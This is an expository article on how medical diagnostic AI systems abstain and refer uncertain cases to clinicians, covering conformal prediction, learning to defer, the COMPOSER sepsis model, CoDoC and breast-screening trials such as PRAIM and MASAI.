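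Developers run the training cases through the network and store the list for each one. For each new patient, the software computes the list and measures its distance from the nearest stored lists. To set a limit, the developers measure the same distance for a separate group of ordinary patients and might choose the value that 95% of them fall within. The system refers any patient beyond that limit to a clinician.

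In the earlier blood-test example, the model was almost certain about a patient with a value of 15, although the training values ran only from 3 to 7. A confidence check would miss this patient, but a distance check would refer them because the nearest training patient is 8 units away, twice the width of the training range.

The distance check works less well when an unlisted disease resembles a listed one. The network learned its internal representation by separating the listed classes, so it may have discarded details that didn't help with that task. For example, a network can learn to distinguish hives from shingles and cellulitis without keeping the details that separate hives from contact dermatitis. It may then represent the two similarly, in which case the distance check will pass a case of dermatitis as a typical case of hives. The check can also refer patients unnecessarily. If the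 training data included few people over 85, many patients in that age group may lie far from the stored cases even when the model would diagnose them correctly.

Another approach is to add an "other" class. The developers collect examples of conditions that are not on the list, label them all "other" and train the network to recognise them along with the listed diseases. Rare conditions with too few cases for their own class are useful examples. The new class adds a term to the softmax. In the earlier example, scores of 2, 0 and −1 gave a photograph of contact dermatitis an 84% probability of urticaria. If the new class scores 3, it receives 70% of the probability and urticaria only 26%, so the system refers the patient.

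This depends on the network having learned to give dermatitis a high "other" score. If the "other" score is −1 instead, urticaria still gets 81%. Images labelled "other" have no typical appearance, so a network can learn only what separates the listed diseases from the examples of "other" that someone collected. In the 2019 skin-image contest, some teams trained on healthy skin, warts and cysts, but most of the test images of unlisted conditions showed scars and inflammation.

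An "other" class is best at catching the unlisted conditions a clinic expects to see, while a distance check can catch some that nobody thought to collect examples of. Using both makes sense, but neither will reliably catch a new disease that looks like a listed one.

### Measuring confidence

The simplest confidence check compares the model's highest class probability with a threshold, which the designer can set by Chow's rule.

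Entropy takes the other probabilities into account as well. For k classes it is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₖ log₂ pₖ)

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely, with a maximum of about 1.58 for three classes. Probabilities of 60%, 40% and 0% have an entropy of 0.97, while 60%, 20% and 20% have an entropy of 1.37. A system that referred cases above 1.2 would release the label in the first case and withhold it in the second, although the label is equally likely to be correct in both. Top-class probability is therefore the better choice if the aim is to limit wrong labels. Entropy is more useful when it matters how many diagnoses remain open, for instance because each would need a different test. With two classes, both measures rank patients in the same order, so the choice makes no difference.

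Both measures are hard to interpret if the probabilities are too high, as they often are in deep networks. Temperature scaling is a simple correction. It divides every raw score by a number T before applying the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + … + exp(zₖ/T))

Developers choose T with labelled cases that they did not use for training. They pick the value that minimises the average of −log p, where p is the probability given to the correct class. This average penalises confident mistakes heavily. A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. With T = 2, the scores 2, 0 and −1 give 63%, 23% and 14% instead of 84%, 11% and 4%.

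Temperature scaling keeps the classes in the same order, so it never changes the model's chosen label. In a model with two classes, it also doesn't change which patients look most certain. It brings the predicted probabilities closer to the observed frequencies, which a designer needs in order to apply a threshold based on costs. Because a single T applies to every patient, it corrects average overconfidence but can leave particular groups badly calibrated. It also does little for unfamiliar cases. With T = 2, the patient with the blood value of 15 still has a probability above 99.99%.

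Developers can also train several models, such as five networks trained on the same data from different random starting points, then average their probabilities and use the spread as a measure of uncertainty. Kompa and colleagues give an example using logistic regression, a much simpler type of model, which shows that the method does not depend on a model's internal workings. They drew 1,000 random samples from a set of heart-disease records and trained a model on each. One patient had an average predicted risk of 55% with a standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points, and another had an average of 65% with a standard deviation of 15.3. They would flag the second patient as needing more information because of the larger spread.

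Disagreement among models can distinguish two situations with the same average prediction. If five models all give a patient a 50% chance of disease, the patient's data probably fit both answers, and a further test may help. If they give 95%, 90%, 50%, 10% and 5%, the average is still 50%, but the training data don't determine how to classify such a patient. More training cases like this one could reduce the disagreement, but they would do little for a patient whose measurements are inherently ambiguous.

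Five networks need about five times as much computing as one. Monte Carlo dropout is a version that needs less. It runs a single network many times, randomly switching off some of its units each time, and measures how much the output varies. Kompa and colleagues report that both methods are easy to add to existing networks and give good uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar data. But networks trained on the same cases can make the same mistakes. If none of the training photographs showed contact dermatitis, all five networks may identify it as hives.

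### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a set of possible diagnoses. The method has a mathematical guarantee about how often the set will include the correct diagnosis, even if the probabilities are poorly calibrated.

Suppose a hospital wants the set to include the correct diagnosis for 90% of patients. It takes 99 patients with known diagnoses whom the developers did not use for training, called the calibration patients. It runs the model on each one and calculates a score equal to one minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct diagnosis, so a high score means the model did badly. For example, if a patient has cellulitis and the model gave cellulitis a 70% probability, the score is 0.30.

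The hospital then sorts the 99 scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (99 + 1) × 0.90, which is the 90th. Suppose it is 0.55. For each new patient the system keeps every class whose score would be 0.55 or less, so every class with a probability of at least 0.45. Three patients might then have these results:

| Probabilities | Classes kept | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85, 0.10, 0.05 | One | Release |
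| 0.48, 0.46, 0.06 | Two | Refer |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | None | Refer |

The 90% comes from how the new patient's score, calculated with the true diagnosis, ranks among the 99 calibration scores. If the new patient comes from the same source as the calibration patients, the score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest calibration score, in which case the set contains the true diagnosis. Ties can only raise this chance.

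This assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration patients and the new patient were equally likely to arrive in any order. It can fail when the patients or equipment change. It also fails for a disease not on the list, because no set can contain the correct answer. The photograph of contact dermatitis with probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4% would produce a set containing only urticaria, and the system would release it.

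Even when the assumption holds, the 90% guarantee does not apply to the labels the system releases. Suppose that among 1,000 patients, 500 get one class, 480 get two and 20 get none. If all 480 two-class sets contain the correct diagnosis, the system needs only 420 correct answers among the 500 single-class results to reach 900. It would then meet the guarantee even though 80 of the 500 labels it released were wrong, a selective risk of 16%. The referred patients raise the average because most of their sets contain two of the three possible classes, which makes them more likely to include the correct diagnosis.

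With a threshold of 0.45, a patient with class probabilities of 0.46, 0.44 and 0.10 gets a one-class set, so this rule releases the label. If the model is well calibrated, that label is more likely to be wrong than right. A designer can prevent this by also requiring a minimum top-class probability, or by choosing a method that controls selective risk directly. Kompa and colleagues describe methods of the second kind, in which the designer specifies an acceptable level of risk for the cases the model classifies and the required level of confidence that the system will meet it.

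The guarantee is also an average over all patients. If the sets are correct for 95% of 900 patients with a common disease but only 45% of 100 patients with a rare one, the overall rate is still 90%. Kompa and colleagues compare this to giving someone the average survival rate for their cancer instead of a rate based on their own condition. They note that no conformal method can offer a general guarantee for each individual patient. A hospital can calibrate each disease separately, but it then needs enough patients with each one.

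The 90% coverage is also an average over possible groups of calibration patients. A hospital uses only one group, so its actual coverage of the true diagnosis would vary around 90%, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points for a group of 99 patients and about 1 point for a group of 999.

Raising the target leads to more referrals. For 99%, the hospital would have to use the largest of its 99 scores. If that is 0.92, the system keeps every class with a probability of at least 0.08, and the patient with 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05 now gets two classes and a referral. Lowering the target, or using a very accurate model, makes the sets smaller and can leave many of them empty. If the chosen score is 0.20, a patient with a top probability of 0.75 gets an empty set without being unusual. An empty set is a reason to refer, but it isn't good evidence that the input is unfamiliar.

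*Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor* applies the same idea to the risk of dying from sepsis. When its model cannot rule out either survival or death, the system assigns the patient both labels and flags the case for a clinician.

### Release or referral

The last step combines the results of the checks. The safest rule is to refer a patient who fails any check and to count a check that did not run as failed.

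Small referral rates add up when a model has several checks. If each of three checks refers 5% of the patients whom the model could have classified correctly, and the checks fail independently, about 14% of those patients will go to a clinician unnecessarily. Developers who tune each check separately can overlook this, so they should choose the thresholds together and measure the total referral rate.

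### COMPOSER's conformal check

COMPOSER is a deep learning model that estimates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. It updates the estimate every hour from a patient's vital signs, laboratory results and other records. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues designed it to mark unfamiliar cases as "indeterminate" instead of scoring them (*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, 2021). Their main aim was to reduce false alarms.

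Hospital records are full of old and missing measurements, so COMPOSER begins by giving less weight to older values. It multiplies each measurement by

2 × (1 − 1 / (1 + exp(−α² × δ / 24)))

where δ is the number of hours since the measurement and α is a number that the model learns for each variable. A new measurement has a weight of 1. With α = 1, the value from which training started, a day-old measurement has a weight of 0.54. Because the software has already rescaled the data so that 0 is the average, an old value gradually fades towards the average. This avoids relying on stale results, but it could make a patient with few recent measurements look ordinary, which is one reason the model needs a separate check.

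A small network then condenses the data into 40 numbers, the internal representation. COMPOSER compares these numbers with two stored sets of training examples, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. The developers chose the examples partly because they had little missing data and the model's errors on them were small, so the sets represent conditions in which the model works well.

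The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are in the same proportions and falls as the proportions diverge. For the new case and each stored example, the software adds up the similarities to the examples in a set and reverses the sign, so a higher total means a less typical case. The p-value for a set is the share of its examples that are at least as atypical as the new case. For example, if each set had 1,000 examples, and 30 of those with sepsis and 80 of those without it were at least as atypical as the new case, the p-values would be 0.03 for the sepsis set and 0.08 for the other.

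COMPOSER calculates a risk score if either p-value is above 0.05, so it would accept this case. If both are 0.05 or lower, it marks the hour as indeterminate. In the example with 99 patients, the conformal method was applied after the model and produced a set of diagnoses. COMPOSER uses conformal methods before the final prediction to test whether the input is familiar, so its 95% confidence level doesn't measure how often the risk scores are correct.

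Cosine similarity depends only on the proportions among the numbers in a list, so a list with every number multiplied by ten counts as identical to the original. If an extreme input scaled up a familiar internal representation in this way, the check would not detect it.

### Retrospective results from 2021

Shashikumar and colleagues tested COMPOSER on past records from intensive care units and emergency departments in two American hospital systems. The whole dataset covered 515,720 patients. COMPOSER marked as indeterminate about 20% of the hourly predictions for patients without sepsis and about 8% of those for patients with sepsis. In the median group of patients, only 1.1% of those with sepsis had every relevant hour marked indeterminate.

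At the hospital system that had supplied no training data, COMPOSER produced 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour in intensive care, compared with 0.296 for a simpler neural network. In a unit with 20 patients, that is roughly one false alarm an hour instead of six. In the emergency department, COMPOSER's false alarm rate was 78% lower than the simpler network's.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of abstention, because the simpler network also lacked the system for weighting old measurements. In intensive care, the share of alarms that were correct was similar, at 24.3% for COMPOSER and 23.0% for the simpler network. If both figures count alarms in the same way, COMPOSER must have given far fewer correct alarms as well as far fewer false ones. Some of the missing correct alarms may have been repeats for the same patient, since COMPOSER still gave at least one warning for 91% of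 the intensive care patients who had sepsis.

Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate result differently from a low-risk one. They suggest grouping indeterminate cases by the amount of missing data and by the risk score the model would have given, so that one group might get more blood tests and another a closer look. A hospital could also track the share of indeterminate results each month and review the model if it rises.

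### The before-and-after study

The team then deployed COMPOSER at two emergency departments at the University of California San Diego. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from before the launch in December 2022 with 1,152 from the following five months. Nurses who opened a patient's record saw an alert if the risk score had passed a threshold. An indeterminate hour has no score, so it would have produced no alert, just like a low-risk hour. This could still be fail-safe if staff kept looking for sepsis as they had before.

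After the launch, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital, down from 10.3% before. Boussina and colleagues estimated that the figure would have risen to 11.4% without COMPOSER (95% interval 9.8% to 13.0%). Their forecast came from a statistical model of the earlier months, adjusted for season, patients' age and illness, COVID-19 and how busy the departments were. The difference of 1.9 percentage points between the forecast and actual death rates corresponds to 22 deaths avoided. Patients received the full recommended set of sepsis treatments and tests in 53.4% of cases, compared with a forecast of 48.4%.

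The observed death rate dropped by only 0.8 points, so more than half of the estimated fall comes from the forecast that deaths would otherwise have risen. A rise would not have been surprising, since the five months included a winter, when sepsis outcomes are usually worse. But the earlier data covered only two winters, both during the pandemic, which is little to base a forecast on.

The design also makes it hard to tell what caused the improvement. The study was not randomised, and both departments adopted the system at the same time, so there was no comparison group. Staff had received months of preparation and training that could have made them more alert to sepsis. The fall in deaths was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals. Boussina and colleagues did not measure the effects on patients who turned out not to have sepsis, some of whom may have received antibiotics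 they didn't need.

Every patient after the launch had the complete system, including the risk score, the conformal check and the nurse's alert. The study provides some evidence that the system as a whole may save lives, but it can't show whether marking cases as indeterminate contributed anything. That would require a comparison with the same model and alerts without the check.

### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

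A 2025 version, COMPOSER-LLM, gives uncertain cases to a large language model before deciding whether to send an alert. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) defines these as cases with a risk score between 0.50 and 0.75. The system sends an alert for any score above that range and none for a score below it. The conformal check still rejects unfamiliar cases first and marks them indeterminate, so the language model reviews only borderline scores.

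The language model reads the clinical notes, which the original COMPOSER does not use, and looks for signs and symptoms. It answers each question three times, and the software takes the majority answer. A separate calculator then combines the findings to rank 19 conditions, severe sepsis and 18 others that can resemble it. The system sends an alert if severe sepsis is among the top five and the language model has also found a suspicion of bacterial infection. In effect, this automates the request for more data when the answer may already be in the patient's record.

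On past cases, 52.9% of COMPOSER-LLM's alerts were correct, compared with 22.6% for COMPOSER alone, while the share of sepsis cases detected stayed almost the same (72.1% and 72.9%). Simply asking the language model whether the patient had sepsis worked much worse, detecting 34.4% of cases, with 35.1% of alerts correct. The researchers then ran COMPOSER-LLM on live data from 754 emergency visits in May and June 2024 and got similar results. Clinicians did not see the alerts, so the trial could not show any effect on patients.

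The researchers scored alerts generously. They counted an alert as correct for a patient with sepsis if sepsis ranked among the top five conditions, but as false for a patient without sepsis only if sepsis ranked first. In use, the system could send an alert for a patient without sepsis when sepsis ranked third, and this scoring would not count it as a mistake. The study also included only patients with at least one risk score above 0.50, so the missed cases would not include anyone with sepsis whose scores all stayed below that level or whose every hour was indeterminate.

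COMPOSER-LLM uses one opaque model, a language model, to check another, and the language model can prevent an alert without human involvement. If the language model finds no suspicion of infection in the notes of a patient with a risk score of 0.70, the system sends no alert at that hour, whereas the original COMPOSER, with its threshold of 0.60, would have notified a nurse.

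## Dividing cases between the model and the clinician

A referral improves the diagnosis only if the clinician who receives the case is more likely than the model to be right. Every check in an abstention layer measures something about the input or the model, not the clinician's accuracy. Chow's rule in its basic form also leaves out the clinician's accuracy, because it assigns the same fixed penalty to every referral.

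Suppose a model is 80% likely to be right about each of two patients, while the clinician is 95% likely to be right about the first and 60% about the second. A system that refers every case where the model's confidence is below 85% sends both patients to the clinician.

| Policy | First patient | Second patient | Expected correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer both | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.55 |
| Refer neither | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
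| Refer only the first | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.75 |

Referring both patients is worse than referring neither. No threshold can achieve 1.75, because the model is equally confident about both patients, so any threshold refers both or neither.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that looks for melanoma. The model does badly on the rare melanomas without pigment, so it refers any case that might be one. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, it is better to use the model's uncertain answer. With a disease the doctor knows well, a referral may be worthwhile even when the model is fairly confident. Such differences also occur in practice. In a study of liver scans, *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* (2025), radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model was better at diagnosing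 early scarring.

### Learning to defer

Madras and colleagues called their solution learning to defer. When developers train an ordinary model with a reject option, they charge it a fixed penalty for each referral. Learning to defer replaces the penalty with the loss from the clinician's own answer to that case. Training then minimises the total, over all past cases, of

(1 − s) × (loss from the model's answer) + s × (loss from the clinician's answer)

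where s is 1 if the system refers the case and 0 if it doesn't. Madras and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to the older method if the clinician's loss is the same on every case. The two methods differ only because clinicians are better at some cases than others.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the best possible rule when all errors are equally bad. The system should refer a case if the clinician's probability of being right is at least as high as the model's highest class probability. If each referral carries a penalty c, the clinician's probability must exceed the model's by at least c. With c = 0.2, even the first patient in the example should stay with the model, because the difference is only 0.15.

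To train a network to follow this rule, they add "refer" to its list of classes. For each training case, the loss is −log p, where p is the output for the correct diagnosis. If the clinician also got the case right, the loss has a second term, −log q, where q is the output for "refer". All the outputs sum to 1, so p and q can't both be large. Let a be the clinician's probability of being right. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, training makes the output for each diagnosis equal to its true probability divided by 1 + a, and the output for "refer" equal to a divided by 1 + a.

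For the first patient, the top diagnosis gets 0.80/1.95, or 41%, and "refer" gets 0.95/1.95, or 49%, so the system refers. For the second, the top diagnosis gets 50% and "refer" gets 38%, so the system reports the diagnosis. A designer should not display the 41% as the probability of disease. Dividing it by one minus the "refer" output recovers the original 80%.

A simpler design is to train the diagnostic model first, train a second model to predict when the clinician will be right, and then compare the diagnostic model's probability of being right with the clinician's. Mozannar and Sontag object that a diagnostic model trained this way cannot adapt to the clinician. In their example, the clinician correctly diagnoses everyone in the larger of two groups of patients. A simple model trained on all the patients fits both groups poorly. A model trained together with the referral rule can ignore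 the larger group and learn to diagnose the smaller one.

Because a jointly trained model specialises, it may be poor at diagnosing the patients it normally refers, and so offer little help if the clinicians are away or the referral queue is full. A hospital should consider this before choosing joint training. Madras and colleagues mention a way to train the referral rule without affecting the diagnostic part, which keeps the model useful by itself.

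The model's uncertainty is still useful as one input to the decision. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) added it to learning to defer and tested the result on data that included chest X-rays. For fluid around the lungs, the version with uncertainty referred 36% of patients, compared with 69% for the original. Both had an F1 score, which combines the share of disease detected with the share of positive results that are correct, of 0.96.

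### Data on clinicians, and what happens when they change

Learning to defer requires the input, the correct diagnosis and a clinician's decision for every training case. Ordinary medical records often lack one of these. If the recorded diagnosis is just the clinician's decision, the clinician will always appear to be right, so the correct diagnosis must come from another source, such as a biopsy. The clinician must also have decided without seeing the model's output, or the data will show how clinicians decide with that output rather than alone.

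Such data were so hard to obtain that much of the early evidence came from simulated experts. Madras and colleagues added them to real datasets, and Mozannar and Sontag did the same in their chest X-ray experiment. These tests show that the method can exploit a difference in skill when one exists, but not how large or stable such differences are among real doctors.

The clinician's accuracy needs to be stable because the method treats it as fixed. Suppose a less experienced doctor replaces the one in the example and is only 60% likely to be right about the first patient. The system still refers that patient and keeps the second, so the expected number of correct answers falls from 1.75 to 1.40, below the 1.60 from using no referral at all. If the replacement is instead a specialist who is 95% likely to be right about each patient, the system still keeps the second patient, even though the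 specialist would be more likely than the model to be right. The model's accuracy is unchanged in both situations, so monitoring only the model would not reveal the problem.

Madras and colleagues suggest training on decisions from many people, since clinicians tend to make some of the same mistakes. A system trained this way is less affected when one doctor leaves, but it loses some of the benefit of adapting to individuals. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes later extensions of the method to several experts and to whole populations of them, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses experts who vary. In practice, a hospital needs to keep collecting independent decisions from its current staff, including on some cases the system would normally decide itself.

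A learned division can also reduce unfairness or add to it. If doctors are biased against a group of patients, referring more of that group to them increases the effect of the bias. Madras and colleagues point out that a less biased model should then keep more of those cases, even when its predictions for them are less certain.

### CoDoC

Most hospitals can't retrain the diagnostic products they buy. CoDoC was an early attempt to learn which cases to leave to the model and which to send to a clinician, without changing the model. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues at Google and its partners described it in a 2022 preprint, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, and in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. CoDoC learns only from the model's score, the clinician's reading and the true diagnosis in each past case, and it never uses the image.

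For each score, CoDoC estimates from past cases how well the model and the clinicians performed. It refers a new patient to a clinician if the clinicians did better at that patient's score. The user chooses how to weigh sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the system detects, against specificity, the share of people without it whom the system clears. Because few past cases may have any particular score, CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores. Without smoothing, many pairs of thresholds can fit a small dataset equally well, and some will work badly on new patients.

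CoDoC makes the same decision for everyone with the same score, so it can't treat the two patients at 80% differently. The clinician is right about those two patients 77.5% of the time on average, so CoDoC would refer neither and get 1.60 correct answers. That is better than the 1.55 from the fixed threshold but worse than the 1.75 that a system using the image might achieve. However, CoDoC needs far less data than such a system, and it works with a product whose inner workings the hospital can't access. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) say in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* that CoDoC usually needs a few hundred cases.

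The largest test used mammograms from 25,856 women screened at two English centres. Of these women, 414 were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. Two readers normally interpret each British mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. When CoDoC referred some cases to these readers and used the model's result for the rest, specificity rose from 96.1% to 96.9% and sensitivity was about the same (68.3%, compared with 67.6%). Human readings per case fell from 2.1 to 0.7. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives, although the rounded specificity figures imply a reduction of about a fifth.

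At a New York hospital where one radiologist reads each mammogram, CoDoC raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9% using a different manufacturer's model. Sensitivity stayed at 96.7%, but the test set contained only about 30 cancers, so missing one more would have lowered sensitivity by about three percentage points.

The tuberculosis results are more informative about when to use such a system. The researchers tested CoDoC with five commercial products on chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh. It improved the specificity of three products by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points without a significant loss of sensitivity, but didn't improve the two most accurate ones. To find out whether a better referral rule could have improved those two, the researchers trained CoDoC on the test cases themselves and allowed it up to ten ranges of scores for referral. Even then, it barely improved on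 the products alone. Referral based on the score could therefore add almost nothing to those two products, because the radiologists weren't usefully better than the model in any range of scores. A hospital can run the same check on its own past cases before paying for a referral system.

In the English data, CoDoC also improved the sensitivity or specificity of every reader whose decisions were not used to train it, so it can tolerate some changes of staff. But these readers worked in the same screening programme as the others, so the result is weak evidence of how CoDoC would perform in a hospital with different training or working practices.

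A separate risk is that the model's scores change. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes how Google ran a mammography model on 9,266 live cases at 12 sites without letting it affect care. The live cases differed enough from the earlier data that the thresholds needed resetting. A rule for dividing cases between the model and the clinician would need the same correction if it had been learned from the old scores.

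All the CoDoC results come from historical records. Dvijotham and Cemgil call the research "purely theoretical", and the calculations assume that clinicians would read a referred case just as they did before the system existed. The tuberculosis evaluation also covered only that disease. A radiologist may notice a tumour or an enlarged heart on the same X-ray, but that benefit is lost when the model decides the case alone.

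### Guided deferral with language models

In most referral systems, the clinician receives the case without an explanation of why it was difficult. *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (Strong, Men and Noble, 2024) proposes guided deferral, in which a language model sends its reasoning along with the case. The system classifies written medical reports by whether they describe a particular disorder. For each report, the model outputs its best reason for the diagnosis, its best reason against it, a conclusion and a probability.

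The system can use either of two probability estimates, or their average. One is the probability that the language model writes in its answer, and the other comes from a small network that takes the language model's internal values as input. The system calculates 2 × |p − 0.5|, where p is the estimate used, which gives 0 for a probability of 50% and 1 for a probability of 0% or 100%. It refers the case to a clinician if the result is below a chosen threshold.

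One of their examples is a spinal scan report that describes a narrowed opening at the base of the spine pressing on a nerve, but doesn't use the term "foraminal stenosis". The model lists the narrowing as evidence for foraminal stenosis and the missing term as evidence against it, and gives a probability of 60%. The confidence measure is therefore 0.2, so the system would refer the report if the threshold were 0.3. A clinician could settle this case quickly, because foraminal stenosis means a narrowing of that opening. The guidance is useful here mainly because it shows that the model's reason for doubt is weak.

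Strong and colleagues use a fairly small open model so that a hospital can run it on its own computers and keep patient data private. A larger model wrote the training answers, and the researchers discarded those that contradicted the human labels. Guided deferral changes what the clinician receives, but the choice of cases still depends only on the model's confidence. If the threshold were high enough, it would refer both patients in the two-patient example and provide a written explanation for each.

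### Decision referral in German breast screening

The largest trials of dividing cases between a model and clinicians have been in breast screening. In Germany's national programme, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either finds something suspicious, a group of radiologists discusses the case and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the PRAIM study of Vara MG, a commercial product. Vara MG uses decision referral, so it makes a prediction only when its score is very low or very high. It tags the least suspicious scans, intended to be about 60% of the total, as normal. For roughly the most suspicious 1.5%, it prepares an alert called the safety net.

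The safety net stays hidden while the radiologist reads the scan. If the radiologist calls the scan normal but the software has found a suspicious area, the software shows an alert and marks that area. The radiologist can then change the decision or reject the alert. This order makes it harder for the radiologist to rely on the software from the start. The "normal" tag lacks this protection because radiologists see it in their list of cases before they open the scan.

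The study covered 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The AI group consisted of the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two radiologists had used the AI viewer. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, a relative increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000.

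Radiologists saw 2,233 safety-net alerts and accepted 1,077 of them. The accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses, so about one in 11 of all the alerts led to the diagnosis of a cancer that the radiologist had initially passed as normal. This is direct evidence that the alerts caught mistakes, though the other reader might have caught some of them anyway.

The overall comparison is less secure because radiologists chose which viewer to use for each scan. Some used the AI viewer for scans tagged as normal and switched to other software for harder ones, partly because the AI viewer lacked a useful zoom function. This put more low-risk women in the AI group. The unadjusted detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, so more than half of the reported difference comes from the adjustment. Correcting for the switching is reasonable, and the result held in several alternative analyses, but a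 randomised trial would not have needed such a large correction. The research team also included staff from the manufacturer.

It is also unclear how many of the extra cancers needed treatment. Of the additional 1.0 per 1,000, about 0.6 were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that are confined to the milk ducts and may never become dangerous. The increase in invasive cancers was about 0.4 per 1,000, and its confidence interval included zero. Eisemann and colleagues will need two to three years of follow-up to see whether fewer women develop cancer between screening rounds.

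In PRAIM, radiologists read every scan tagged as normal, but spent a median of 16 seconds on each, compared with 30 seconds for scans without a prediction. In the AI group, they recalled 1,905 women whose scans had this tag and found 20 cancers. If nobody had read the scans tagged as normal, the programme would have avoided nearly 1,900 recalls that found no cancer but missed those 20 cancers.

Eisemann and colleagues simulated this policy. It would have reduced the number of scans to read by 56.7%, while the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than the control group's and the recall rate 15.0% lower. Most of the gain in detection would remain because the safety net finds far more cancers than would be missed by leaving scans unread. But the simulation can't include cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed, and it assumes that radiologists would read just as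 well if they no longer saw the easy scans.

### The randomised trial in Sweden

The MASAI trial avoided PRAIM's selection problem by assigning women at random. It included 105,934 women recruited at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, scans scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scored 10 went to two. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

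The trial therefore divided radiologists' effort according to risk, and at least one radiologist read every scan. Neither MASAI nor PRAIM tested what happens when software clears a woman and no human reads her scan.

In earlier results, the AI arrangement detected 338 cancers among 53,043 women, 29% more than standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44% (Applied Radiology, *MASAI Trial Demonstrates AI-Assisted Mammography Screening Increases Cancer Detection, Decreases Radiologist Workload*). The final results, which *The Lancet* published in January 2026, concern interval cancers, which appear after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Interval cancers include cancers that the readers missed and cancers that grew quickly after the scan.

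Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the researchers' standard for being no worse, which they had set in advance to allow a rate up to 20% higher. The result does not establish the 12% reduction in interval cancers reported in AusDoc's headline, because the interval also includes an increase of up to 18%.

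Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The 80.5% means that screening found 338 of the AI group's 420 cancers, and the other 82 were interval cancers. A programme can raise sensitivity by finding dangerous cancers earlier, but also by finding slow-growing ones that would have caused no symptoms for years. The AI group had about 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the 76 may have been important cancers that would otherwise have been found at the next round, so longer follow-up could still show a benefit.

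MASAI is strong evidence that a programme like Sweden's can replace many second readings without losing accuracy. It can't show how much of the result came from the risk scores and how much from the marks on the images, because every woman in the AI group had both. The trial also tested only one product, in one part of Sweden. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have already started to use AI in screening.

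### Signing off normal chest X-rays

Some chest X-ray software goes further than either screening study by using a rule-out zone with no human reader. It issues a final report when it finds no abnormality and leaves every other X-ray to a radiologist.

Suppose a hospital tries such software on 1,500 past X-rays, of which 1,100 are abnormal and 400 are normal. The software flags 99% of the abnormal X-rays and signs off 120 of the normal ones, which is 30% of the normal X-rays but only 8% of the total.

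The saving is small because most of these patients have something wrong with their chests. It would probably be larger in a clinic that mostly sees healthy people. But the software also reports 11 abnormal X-rays as normal, so about 8% of its 131 reports are wrong. How much these errors matter depends on what the software missed, since a small old scar is less serious than a tumour.

When a model is tested on past X-rays, every patient has still had a human reading. Good results would support a trial in which radiologists keep checking a sample of the X-rays the model signs off, but wouldn't show that patients would be as safe without those checks.

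### Assigning cases or assisting with all of them

In PRAIM and MASAI, radiologists used the software's output while reading. An alternative is to give each case entirely to the model or entirely to a clinician who doesn't see the model's prediction. The argument for this is that clinicians may use a prediction badly. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* warns that showing radiologists AI results directly can bias them without their noticing, and that senior radiologists may put their own judgement first.

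Combining a model's prediction with one's own reading is hard. A radiologist may give the prediction too little weight, or may treat it as independent evidence even though both opinions come from the same image. If a shadow on an X-ray misleads the radiologist and the model in the same way, their agreement is much weaker confirmation than it seems. If radiologists often make these mistakes in weighing predictions, giving each case to either the radiologist or the model, whichever is more likely to be right, could produce more correct answers than showing the radiologist the prediction in every case.

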